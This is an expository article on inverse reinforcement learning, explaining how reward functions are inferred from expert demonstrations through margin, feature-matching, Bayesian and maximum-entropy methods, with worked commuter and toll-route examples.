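# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Inferring a Reward Function from Expert Behaviour, What It Gains and What It Costs

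## What inverse reinforcement learning asks for

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from a record of someone's behaviour, what goals would make that behaviour the best choice. The expert, as the literature calls them, may be a driver, a pilot steering a robot by remote control, or a household deciding when to replace its car. The record consists of demonstrations, which are sequences of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took. The inferred goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better actions. A computer can then search for behaviour that earns a high reward, either to predict what the expert will do next or to do the same job itself. Control engineers and economists study much the same problem under other names. An encyclopedia entry titled *Inverse Reinforcement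 Learning* lists "inverse optimal control", "plan recognition" and "intent recognition" as synonyms.

### A drive to the shop

Take a driver who goes from home to a shop. The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five ingredients:

- The states are the situations in which the driver has to choose: the junctions, together with anything else that matters there, such as the traffic.
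- The actions are the turns available at each junction.
- The dynamics are the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which say how likely each next state s′ is after action a in state s. A left turn leads to the same street every time, but whether that street is jammed is partly a matter of chance.
- The reward function r(s, a) scores each step, for example minus one for every minute the step takes.
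- The horizon T is the number of steps in one episode, here one trip. Tasks with no natural end have a discount factor γ instead, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

"Markov" refers to an assumption about the states: each one holds everything about the past that bears on the future.

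A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists use "policy" for taxes and regulations, which causes some confusion between the fields.) The value of a policy is the total reward that it earns on average:

J(π, r) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

E is the average over the randomness in the dynamics and the policy. The reward r appears in the brackets on the left because the same policy has different values under different rewards, and IRL depends on this difference.

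Suppose now that the driver has three routes, and ignore traffic. An unguarded left turn is one across oncoming cars without a green arrow.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Unguarded left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road | 10 | $3 | 0 |
| Main road | 14 | none | 0 |
| Back streets | 12 | none | 3 |

In the ordinary problem, we are given a reward and have to find a policy. If the reward counts only minutes, the toll road is the best route. If a dollar of toll is as bad as two minutes of driving and an unguarded left turn is as bad as one, the totals are −16 for the toll road, −14 for the main road and −15 for the back streets, so the main road is best. Finding the policy is called planning or optimal control when the dynamics are known in advance, and reinforcement learning (RL) when a learner has to discover the consequences of its actions by trial and error.

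For some tasks the reward is obvious. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward for driving is much harder to specify, because someone would have to decide exactly how much worse it is to endanger a pedestrian than to roll past a stop sign, and make the same comparison for every other pair of considerations. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes this problem in off-road navigation. Crusher, a robot vehicle that crossed thousands of kilometres of rough terrain, planned its path over a map that gave each patch of ground a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. In systems of this type, engineers changed the code that turned sensor readings into costs more often, and spent more effort on it, than any other part.

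### Behaviour in, reward out

IRL runs the calculation in the other direction. The inputs are the states, the actions, some access to the dynamics, and demonstrations from an expert whose policy is π_E. There is also a reward class, the set of reward functions that the algorithm may choose from. The task is to find a reward r̂ in that class for which

J(π_E, r̂) ≥ J(π, r̂) for every policy π.

The inequality means that no other policy does better than the expert's under the inferred reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition, requiring the inequality to hold from every possible starting state. The version above averages over the usual starting states.

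We can estimate the left side of the inequality from demonstrations alone, by adding up r̂ along each recorded trip and averaging the totals. The right side includes policies that nobody may ever have tried, and their values depend on where their actions would lead. An IRL algorithm therefore also needs either a model of the dynamics or an environment in which to test policies. It can check the inequality for every policy at once by finding the best policy under r̂ and testing whether its value exceeds the expert's.

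Suppose the driver always takes the main road, and the reward is minus the minutes, minus *a* for each dollar of toll, and minus *b* for each unguarded left turn. The main road is at least as good as the toll road if −14 ≥ −10 − 3*a*, so *a* must be at least 4/3. It is at least as good as the back streets if −14 ≥ −12 − 3*b*, so *b* must be at least 2/3. So the driver would accept at least 80 extra seconds to save a dollar and at least 40 to avoid one unguarded left turn. The demonstrations put no upper limit on either number.

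### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning (BC) is a simpler way to use the same demonstrations. It treats them as examples for supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer, and picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. BC uses no reward and no interaction with the environment, and it does not assume that the expert's actions were optimal. In the classic case, from the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau drove a vehicle while a computer recorded coarse camera images and steering angles. He then trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image.

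Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two approaches with a robot that must cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never reached. An inferred reward may instead capture the expert's preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which a planner can apply to streets absent from the demonstrations.

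But learning a reward is not always better than learning a policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field for robotics, treats the choice between BC and IRL as the first question for anyone who applies imitation learning. Where both are possible, the survey bases the choice on whether a reward or a policy describes the desired behaviour more simply. One of its examples favouring the reward is a four-legged robot choosing where to put its feet, because a reward learned for footsteps lets the robot plan them on different terrain.

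### The loop

Most IRL algorithms share one skeleton:

1. Propose a reward from the reward class.
2. Find a good policy for that reward, by planning or by reinforcement learning.
3. Compare the behaviour of that policy with the demonstrations.
4. Revise the reward so that the expert's behaviour scores better relative to the policy's, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the two match closely enough, and return the reward, the policy or both.

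The repeated search for a policy in step 2 is the inner loop, and the changes to the reward make up the outer loop.

On the drive to the shop, the loop might start with *a* and *b* both at zero. The best route is then the toll road, which the driver never takes, so the algorithm raises the penalty on tolls, *a*, to 2. Now the back streets come out best, at −12 against −14 for the main road. The driver never takes those either, and they have more left turns, so the algorithm raises the penalty on left turns, *b*, to 1. The main road, which the driver does take, is now the best route, and the loop stops. Bagnell describes the same process on a terrain map. At first every patch of ground has the same cost, and the planner draws a straight line to the goal. The algorithm then raises the cost of the kinds of ground that the plan crosses but the human driver avoided, and lowers the cost of the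 kinds that the driver crossed but the plan missed.

The example needed three rewards, and each required a search for the best route. These searches were easy with only three routes to compare, but in a large problem each one may be a full reinforcement learning run. Algorithms also differ in how they revise the reward, and therefore in which of the many suitable rewards they find.

### Two reasons to want a reward

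People use IRL for two purposes. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) distinguish cases where "knowledge of the rewards is a goal by itself" from apprenticeship learning, where the aim is to learn a policy from an expert.

For those who want to understand or predict the demonstrator's behaviour, the inferred reward is the goal. Economists use it to predict what people would do under conditions that have never existed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because that tax had hardly varied, past data could not show directly what a cut would do. A team of economists instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would act under other taxes. They concluded that lowering the tax on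 new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, increase total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. On a smaller scale, Brian Ziebart and colleagues inferred the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the trips they had held back for testing.

People who want to imitate an expert use the inferred reward to obtain a policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, like the minutes, tolls and turns above, with unknown weights. They use IRL to learn the task the expert demonstrates.

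The two purposes set different standards of success. For imitation, a wrong reward is good enough if the resulting policy does as well as the expert's under the expert's true reward. An economist who wants to know how drivers would respond to a new toll needs the right reward, because the answer depends on it. Forecasting is in between, since a forecast for familiar roads needs only the right behaviour, while one for a changed road network also depends on the reward. Machine learning researchers have mostly pursued imitation and forecasting, and much of the disagreement over whether IRL works arises because writers apply different standards.

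### Where the problem came from

The inverse question is older than its present name. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criteria would lead to a given optimal policy under the constraints of a control problem, and found ways to solve some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman asked whether, for a given controller of a linear system with one input and one output, there is a cost function that makes the controller optimal. Control engineers call the field that grew from his answer inverse optimal control. Bagnell prefers this older name because most inverse methods assume a known system and an unknown reward, and so invert optimal control, whereas in reinforcement learning the system is unknown at the start.

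Economists have also studied this problem. In 1987 John Rust extended a standard statistical model of one-off choices to choices made over time, where each decision affects later options. His approach is a form of structural estimation, which tries to recover the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour as well as summarise the behaviour. Rust later showed, with Rawat, that the economists' models and a leading family of IRL methods use nearly the same equations, although the two fields developed independently.

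Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. Two require the expert's complete policy. The third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is what most people with demonstrations have. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: explaining what humans and animals are trying to achieve, and building agents that learn a skill from an expert.

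Ng and Russell's case for inferring a reward instead of copying the policy has shaped the field ever since. They wrote that all of reinforcement learning is founded on the assumption that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the point about transfer to Russell, who reasoned that even a slight change in the environment can make the old policy a poor one. If roadworks close a lane of the main road, a driver's best route may change while the driver's dislike of tolls stays the same. How far the assumption holds for a reward that an algorithm has inferred remains an open question.

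### What its advocates claim, and the known difficulties

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, list three benefits of IRL as a way to imitate:

- **Policy space structuring.** IRL narrows a large set of possible policies to those that are optimal, or nearly so, under some reward in a relatively small reward class.
- **Transfer across problems.** A single reward learned from several instances of a task can serve to imitate or forecast the expert in new instances.
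- **Robustness to compounding errors.** Because the learner practises in the environment during training, it should not later drift into states it has never met and make further mistakes there.

The usual IRL algorithms solve a reinforcement learning problem for every reward they try. Swamy and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since it turns the fairly easy problem of imitation into repeatedly solving a harder one. Standard IRL also assumes that the expert acts optimally or nearly so, which people rarely do.

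Many rewards can still fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the optimality condition for any expert, because it makes every policy equally good. Nontrivial rewards can also fit the same behaviour but lead to different choices when conditions change. With *b* still at 1, a driver who values a dollar at two minutes and one who values it at five both take the main road every day, so their demonstrations are identical. If the toll falls to one dollar, the first driver switches to the toll road and the second stays on the main road.

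## Fitting a reward function to demonstrations

The zero reward always satisfies the optimality condition, because it makes every policy optimal. A reward that is the same at every step also satisfies it, provided that all episodes are equally long. (Where some routes have fewer steps than others, a constant penalty per step makes the shortest route best.) Doubling a reward that satisfies the condition, or adding two such rewards together, produces another that satisfies it. Every IRL method therefore needs a second rule to pick one reward, or one policy, from the many that the demonstrations allow.

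### A margin over the next-best action

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell prefer the reward under which the expert's actions outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. The basic form of their rule assumes finitely many states, known dynamics, a reward that depends only on the state, and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state.

Write the reward as a vector r with one number per state. Let P_E be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert acts, so that each row says where the expert's action leads from one state, and let P_a be the same matrix for another action a. The value v of each state under the expert's policy is the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows, v = r + γP_E v. Solving for v gives

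v = (I − γP_E)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's action is the best one in every state if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action does:

(P_E − P_a) v ≥ 0 for every action a, in every state.

The reward in the present state drops out of the comparison because it does not depend on the action. Since v is linear in r, these conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, and a linear programme can choose among the solutions:

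maximise Σ_s [ next-state value of the expert's action − next-state value of the next-best action ] − λ Σ_s |r(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and to |r(s)| ≤ r_max in every state. The first sum is the margin. Without the cap r_max, doubling the reward would double the margin, and the problem would have no solution. The second sum is a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states, on the view that a simple explanation is better than a complicated one.

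The result depends on the size of the penalty, λ. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive a critical value above which the penalty outweighs any margin and the programme returns the zero reward again. They suggest searching for a λ just below it, which gives about the simplest nonzero reward. The cap only sets the reward's scale. On a 16 × 16 grid where one move in ten went in a random direction, their solver took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two are the same up to a positive factor and a random reward would score about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the expert in 94% of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state, so in the other 6% another action is presumably equally good.

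This method's main attraction is that the problem is convex, so a solver finds the global optimum instead of stopping at a local one. Zhu and colleagues have in mind psychology and neuroscience, where researchers estimate an animal's reward function and base later analyses and experiments on it, so a result that nobody can reproduce seriously undermines that later work.

It fails when the expert is inconsistent. Suppose ten commuters share one reward, a weight w times the minutes a trip takes. Route A takes 20 minutes and route B takes 25. Eight commuters take A and two take B. If every choice must be optimal, the two routes must be equally good, so 20w = 25w and w = 0. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same outcome for subjects who pursue several subgoals in turn. To avoid this, they cut the recording into stretches and fit a separate reward to each. That helps with goals that change over time,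 but not with commuters who sometimes pick the slower route.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed only at imitation, so their method does not have to find the right reward. Their weighted sum of k known features is r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists the unknown weights. The value of a policy is then

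J(π, r) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ w · φ(s_t) ] = w · E[ Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t) ] = w · μ(π).

The weights can be factored out of the average because they are the same at every step. This leaves μ(π), the vector of feature expectations, which contains the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. For a driver, these might be the average minutes, tolls and left turns per trip.

If a learner's policy has the same feature expectations as the expert's, the difference in value is w · (μ(π) − μ(π_E)) = w · 0 = 0. This is true for every w. A learner who matches the expert's average minutes, tolls and left turns therefore does exactly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though nobody knows how the expert weighs a toll against a turn. A near match is nearly as good. If the two vectors are at most ε apart and w has length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

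| w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_E) | ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with a random one. In each round it finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it finds the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. Once it stops, a person can inspect the list and choose a policy, or a computer can find the mixture of policies whose feature expectations come closest to the expert's and draw one policy from it at the start of each episode.

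Abbeel and Ng proved that the method needs at most on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds. They also proved that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. Neither number grows with the number of states, which is a strong argument for using the method on large problems. The second bound is very conservative, though. With 15 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value, it comes to about 19,000 demonstrations.

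In practice, Abbeel and Ng used only one demonstration of each driving style. One of them drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles, ranging from avoiding collisions to hitting as many cars as possible, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each. Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced every style. In the careful style, both the driver and the learned policy spent 60% of the time in the right lane and almost never hit another car. The learned weights are less dependable, and the theory gives no guarantees about them. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, but the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight, treating them as slightly desirable.

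### A probability for every reward

Bayesian IRL does not pick a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical problem contains too little information for one answer. In their example, the expert's action in a certain state leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward in any of the three would explain the choice. They start from a prior distribution P(r), which says how plausible each reward is before anyone sees the demonstrations, and update it with a model of how the expert acts:

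P(a | s, r) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b))

Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The number α expresses confidence in the expert. At α = 0 the expert acts at random, and as α grows the best action becomes almost certain. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward given the recorded pairs (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on is

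P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(r) × P(a₁ | s₁, r) × P(a₂ | s₂, r) × …

Under this model, the zero reward makes all actions equally likely, so any clear pattern in the demonstrations is evidence against it. The two commuters on route B lower the probability of rewards that heavily penalise time, but they no longer force the inferred reward to be zero.

The prior can also encode what people already know about the rewards. When most states probably carry no reward, Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero. For adventure games, in which similar situations tend to be about equally valuable, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. They also prove that Ng and Russell's programme returns the peak of the posterior under a Laplace prior, if the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for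 Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this result to most of the IRL algorithms that existed by then. A margin or a penalty in these methods can therefore be read as an unstated prior belief about rewards.

Acting on the posterior requires choosing a single policy. The optimal policy for the mean reward has the smallest loss, averaged over the posterior. This is because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

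The hard part is computing the mean, which Ramachandran and Amir estimate with a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Every step requires Q* for a new reward, but a small change in the reward often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so their sampler replans only when the policy changes. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and good but imperfect experts, their method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still described Bayesian IRL as hard to scale and limited to fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since extended this kind of sampling to continuous state spaces.

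### The most random policy that fits

Feature matching also leaves a choice between policies. Suppose the commuters have a third route, C, which takes 21 minutes, and we know only that they average 21 minutes. Always taking C matches that average, and so does taking A 80% of the time and B 20%.

The principle of maximum entropy chooses the most spread-out distribution that fits the data. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Here, that means taking A 50% of the time, B 12% and C 38%, which gives the required average of 21 minutes. Always taking C would imply that nobody uses A or B, which we have no reason to believe. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies the principle to large populations of interacting agents, calls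 the result "the least biased explanation of the data".

For choices made over time, the relevant quantity is causal entropy, which adds up the randomness of each action given the state in which the expert takes it. Leaving out discounting, it is

H(π) = E[ −log π(a₁ | s₁) − … − log π(a_T | s_T) ].

Maximum causal entropy IRL finds the policy with the highest causal entropy, H(π), among those whose feature expectations equal the expert's. The standard way to solve this problem is to give each feature a Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes mismatch with the expert on that feature, and to adjust the multipliers until the mismatch disappears. The multipliers then serve as reward weights, so the method produces a reward as well as a policy.

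Gleave and Toyer derive the solution in full. For given weights w, the policy is

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

with Q and V defined by the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

In ordinary planning, V(s) would be the largest Q(s, a). The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed version of that maximum. With a finite horizon, we can compute V and Q backwards from the last step. The resulting policy, called soft-optimal, is a softmax, so an action whose Q is one unit higher is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely. No action has probability zero, so the model can account for any demonstration, including a mistaken one.

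To fit the weights, start anywhere and repeat

w ← w + η ( μ(π_E) − μ(π_w) )

where η is a small step size and π_w is the softmax policy for the current weights. The bracket is the gradient, expert features minus model features. If the experts make more left turns than the model does, the weight on left turns goes up. Each update needs μ(π_w), and so a fresh solution of the soft Bellman equations, which is the inner loop of this method.

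Gleave and Toyer show that the same gradient comes from maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. When the reward is linear in the features, the likelihood has no local peaks where the search could get stuck. Maximum likelihood also allows a neural network to replace the weighted sum. The entropy argument no longer applies in that case, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well. Economists derived the softmax, which they call multinomial logit, from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the researcher cannot see everything they take into account. This assumption leads to the same equations as assuming that the expert makes random mistakes.

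The word "causal" matters when outcomes depend on chance. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, originally used a distribution over whole sequences of decisions, which gives the same result when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, one shortcut is to make each path's probability proportional to its chance of happening times the exponential of its reward. Suppose a driver can take a safe road with a total reward of 0, or a gamble that pays 2 or −10 with equal chances. The shortcut gives the safe road a score of exp(0) = 1 and the winning gamble a score of 0.5 × exp(2) ≈ 3.7. The model therefore predicts that drivers gamble 79% of the time, although the gamble is worth −4 on average, because the shortcut treats good luck as something a driver can choose. The soft Bellman equations average over the gamble's outcomes before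 comparing actions, and predict that drivers gamble 2% of the time.

### One game behind the methods

All these methods turn out to be versions of a single game between two players:

min over π, max over f, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

As before, J is expected total reward. One player picks a policy π, and the other picks a reward f from the reward class. The payoff is how far the policy falls short of the expert under f. The reward player tries to make this shortfall large, and the policy player tries to eliminate it.

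If the policy player can copy the expert exactly, it can keep the payoff at zero. The reward player can guarantee at least zero by choosing the zero reward, so the value of the game is zero. A policy that achieves this value does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class, including the true one if the class contains it. The zero reward is harmless here because the reward player gets a higher payoff from any reward under which the policy does worse than the expert.

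For linear rewards with weights of length at most 1, the payoff is w · (μ(π_E) − μ(π)). The reward player maximises it by choosing the unit vector w that points from μ(π) to μ(π_E), which makes the payoff equal to the distance between them. The policy player then minimises that distance, which is feature matching. Abbeel and Ng's search for weights finds the reward player's best reply to all the policies found so far.

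Maximum causal entropy IRL adds a bonus for randomness on the policy player's side:

max over w, min over π, of J(π_E, w) − J(π, w) − H(π)

The weights are now unbounded, so the reward player can scale up any remaining gap without limit, and the payoff stays finite only if the match is exact. For fixed weights, the policy player's best reply is the softmax policy, and the reward player's gradient is then the expert's features minus the model's. For convex reward classes, this change in the order of moves generally doesn't affect the value.

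Gleave and Toyer show that, apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood of a demonstration equals J(π_E, r) − V(s₁), where V(s₁) is the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve from the first state. Maximising the likelihood is therefore equivalent to solving the game with the entropy bonus, and adding the log of a prior to the objective gives the peak of a Bayesian posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model uses Q* in place of the soft Q, so the correspondence is exact only for one-off choices like the commuters'. The posterior also covers all the plausible rewards, whereas the game gives only one.

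Ng and Russell's linear programme needs the most adjustment to fit the form of a game. The reward player moves first and incurs a penalty for complicated rewards. The policy player may only use actions that the expert did not take, since otherwise it could copy the expert and reduce the margin to zero. The payoff sums the margins over states instead of comparing whole episodes.

The game also helps in designing algorithms, because neither player has to find its best move every time. Adversarial methods, for example, train a neural network for each player and improve both in small steps.

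### Two routes, worked through

The ten commuters make the fitting procedure easy to follow. Only routes A and B are available again, and the reward is w per minute. There is one choice per trip, so the softmax gives A a share of

exp(20w) / ( exp(20w) + exp(25w) ) = 1 / (1 + exp(5w)).

With eight drivers on A and two on B, the drivers average 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 25 = 21 minutes.

The weight w starts at 0, so the model splits the drivers evenly and predicts an average of 22.5 minutes. The gradient is the expert average minus the model's average, or 21 − 22.5 = −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes −0.15, and the share of drivers on A rises to 68%. The model now predicts an average of 21.6 minutes, which is still above 21, so the next step lowers the weight again.

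| Updates | Weight per minute | Share of A | Model's average (minutes) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 22.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 68% | 21.60 | −0.60 |
| 2 | −0.210 | 74% | 21.29 | −0.29 |
| 3 | −0.240 | 77% | 21.16 | −0.16 |
| Limit | −0.277 | 80% | 21 | 0 |

The updates stop when the model's average is 21 minutes, which requires A's share to be 80%. That means exp(−5w) = 4, so w = −ln(4)/5 ≈ −0.277.

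Now suppose the commuters face a new pair of routes that take 20 and 22 minutes. With the fitted weight, the probability of choosing the faster one is 1/(1 + exp(−0.277 × 2)), or 64%. A table of past choices could not give this probability, because nobody has chosen between these two routes before. The forecast depends on the assumption that only travel time matters. If some of the eight prefer A because it is easier to park at the far end, the fitted weight partly reflects parking rather than the five-minute difference, and the forecast will be off.

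Ten drivers is also a very small sample. With a flat prior and α = 1, the Bayesian calculation for this one-off choice uses the same likelihood. A weight of −0.15 is 69% as probable as the best-fitting weight, −0.5 is 46% as probable, and zero is 15% as probable. Under these weights, the faster new route's predicted share is 57%, 73% and 50% respectively, so anyone planning a road around the 64% figure should know how uncertain it is.

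### How a bad fit shows

The easiest check is whether the gap between the expert's features and the model's has closed. If it hasn't, the inner loop may have failed to find a good policy for the current reward, or the model of the dynamics may be wrong. It is also possible that no policy can match the expert's averages, which Abbeel and Ng note are noisy when they come from only a few demonstrations. If the commuters' phones start recording a little late, for example, the average might come out at 19 minutes. No mixture of 20 and 25 gives 19, so the gradient settles at −1 and the weight keeps falling indefinitely.

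Weights can also grow without limit while the gap is closing. If all ten commuters take A, every fall in the weight brings the model closer to their average of 20 minutes, but a softmax never gives A a share of exactly 100%, so the fit never finishes. The same happens with any feature that the experts could have encountered but always avoid. A penalty on large weights, or a prior, will stop the growth. The final weight then depends as much on the strength of the penalty or prior as on the commuters, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of how much they dislike delay.

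A weight with an implausible sign is another warning. If only three of the ten commuters had taken the faster road, the fit would have converged without trouble to +0.17, which implies that they prefer longer drives. A missing feature, such as a toll on route A, is a likelier explanation.

Some failures do not show up in the gap. In the earlier example, route A takes 20 minutes, B takes 25 and C takes 21. Suppose that 80% of drivers take A, 20% take B and nobody takes C, perhaps because it goes over a steep hill. A model whose only feature is travel time matches the average of 21 minutes exactly, with a weight of −0.277, but predicts that 38% of drivers take C.

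The likelihood of held-out demonstrations does reveal this. If new drivers choose as the old ones did, the fitted reward's average negative log-likelihood per trip is 0.97 (lower is better). Guessing at random among the three routes scores 1.10 and using the observed shares scores 0.50, so the fitted reward is hardly better than a guess. Computing both reference scores every time is helpful, because a likelihood means little without a comparison.

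Testing the predictions that the model is meant to make is better still. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. They then tested how well it predicted the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination given only the first part of a route. Success on such tests is evidence for the model's forecasts on those roads, but not for the reward it inferred.

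## Choosing which reward functions to consider

Every fitting method searches a class of reward functions chosen beforehand. That choice also restricts how the learner can behave, because its final policy must be optimal, or soft-optimal, for some reward in the class. Swamy and colleagues count this policy space structuring among the benefits of IRL. It helps when it excludes behaviour the expert would never show, but does harm when it excludes the expert's own behaviour.

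Suppose a driver makes ten regular trips, and on each one can take a toll road or a slower free road. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign a road to every trip. If the driver cares only about minutes and dollars, and dislikes spending either, a toll road is worth taking when it saves enough minutes per dollar. If we rank the trips by minutes saved per dollar, the driver will take the toll road on every trip above some cut-off and the free road on the rest, which leaves only 11 possible policies. A driver who pays $3 to save six minutes will also pay on any trip that saves more than two minutes per dollar, including trips that nobody has recorded.

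### Five routes and two weights

A small class can also exclude sensible behaviour. Five routes lead to the same place:

| Route | Minutes | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | $5 |
| B | 24 | $4 |
| C | 25 | $2 |
| D | 30 | none |
| E | 35 | $1 |

The reward class contains every reward of the form −p × minutes − q × toll, where p and q are at least zero and not both zero. If p is zero, only the toll matters and D is best. Otherwise we can divide by p, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and write *a* = q/p for the number of minutes a dollar is worth. The penalties in minutes are then 20 + 5*a* for A, 24 + 4*a* for B, 25 + 2*a* for C, 30 for D and 35 + *a* for E.

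Route A is best when *a* is below 5/3, C when it is between 5/3 and 5/2, and D when it is above 5/2. E is never best, because D is both faster and cheaper. B is never best either, although no other route is both faster and cheaper than B. It is at least as good as A only when *a* is at least 4, and at least as good as C only when *a* is at most 1/2. A driver who takes A on two days out of three and C on the third pays $4 on average, the same as on B, and spends an average of 2⅓ fewer minutes on the road. Every reward function in the class adds up minutes and tolls in fixed proportions, so at least one of A and C must always score better than B.

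Yet B is a reasonable choice. A driver who takes the fastest route that costs no more than $4 will choose B every day, but no reward in this class represents that driver. Soft-optimal policies hardly help, because they choose B at most about 23.5% of the time, and at that maximum they choose A 39% of the time. Allowing negative weights can make B the best route, but only for someone who enjoys both long journeys and paying tolls. An algorithm that doesn't restrict the signs of the weights could therefore fit this driver's choices and return an absurd reward.

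### When the class rules nothing out

At the other extreme, a class that contains every possible reward excludes almost no behaviour. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and define the reward as

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

At the last step there is no future to consider, so the soft Bellman equations give Q(s, a) = log π(a | s). The value of the state is then

V(s) = log Σ_a exp( log π(a | s) ) = log Σ_a π(a | s) = log 1 = 0.

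The last step adds nothing to the value of earlier steps, so the same calculation works at the step before it, and so on back to the start. The soft-optimal policy is exp(Q − V), which equals π. Every such policy is therefore soft-optimal for some reward, and an unrestricted class of rewards constrains the learner no more than having no reward at all.

If we give each route a separate reward, for example, we can reproduce the choices of a driver who takes route B 96% of the time and each of the other four routes 1% of the time. The reward is log 0.96 ≈ −0.04 for B and log 0.01 ≈ −4.6 for each of the others. This reward function contains no information about a sixth route.

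Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that entropy-regularised IRL over a class of such log-probability rewards is equivalent to BC over the corresponding policies. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) similarly argues that ordinary training of a language model on an expert's text is equivalent to an IRL objective, and that researchers can extract a reward for every word fragment from the trained model. Inferring a reward changes the result only if some rewards are unavailable or harder to learn than others.

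### How many demonstrations a small class needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a restricted class of reward functions and compare the two-player game with an entropy bonus to maximum likelihood over the class's soft-optimal policies. The two methods are equivalent if data is unlimited or the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise, chance can make their results differ.

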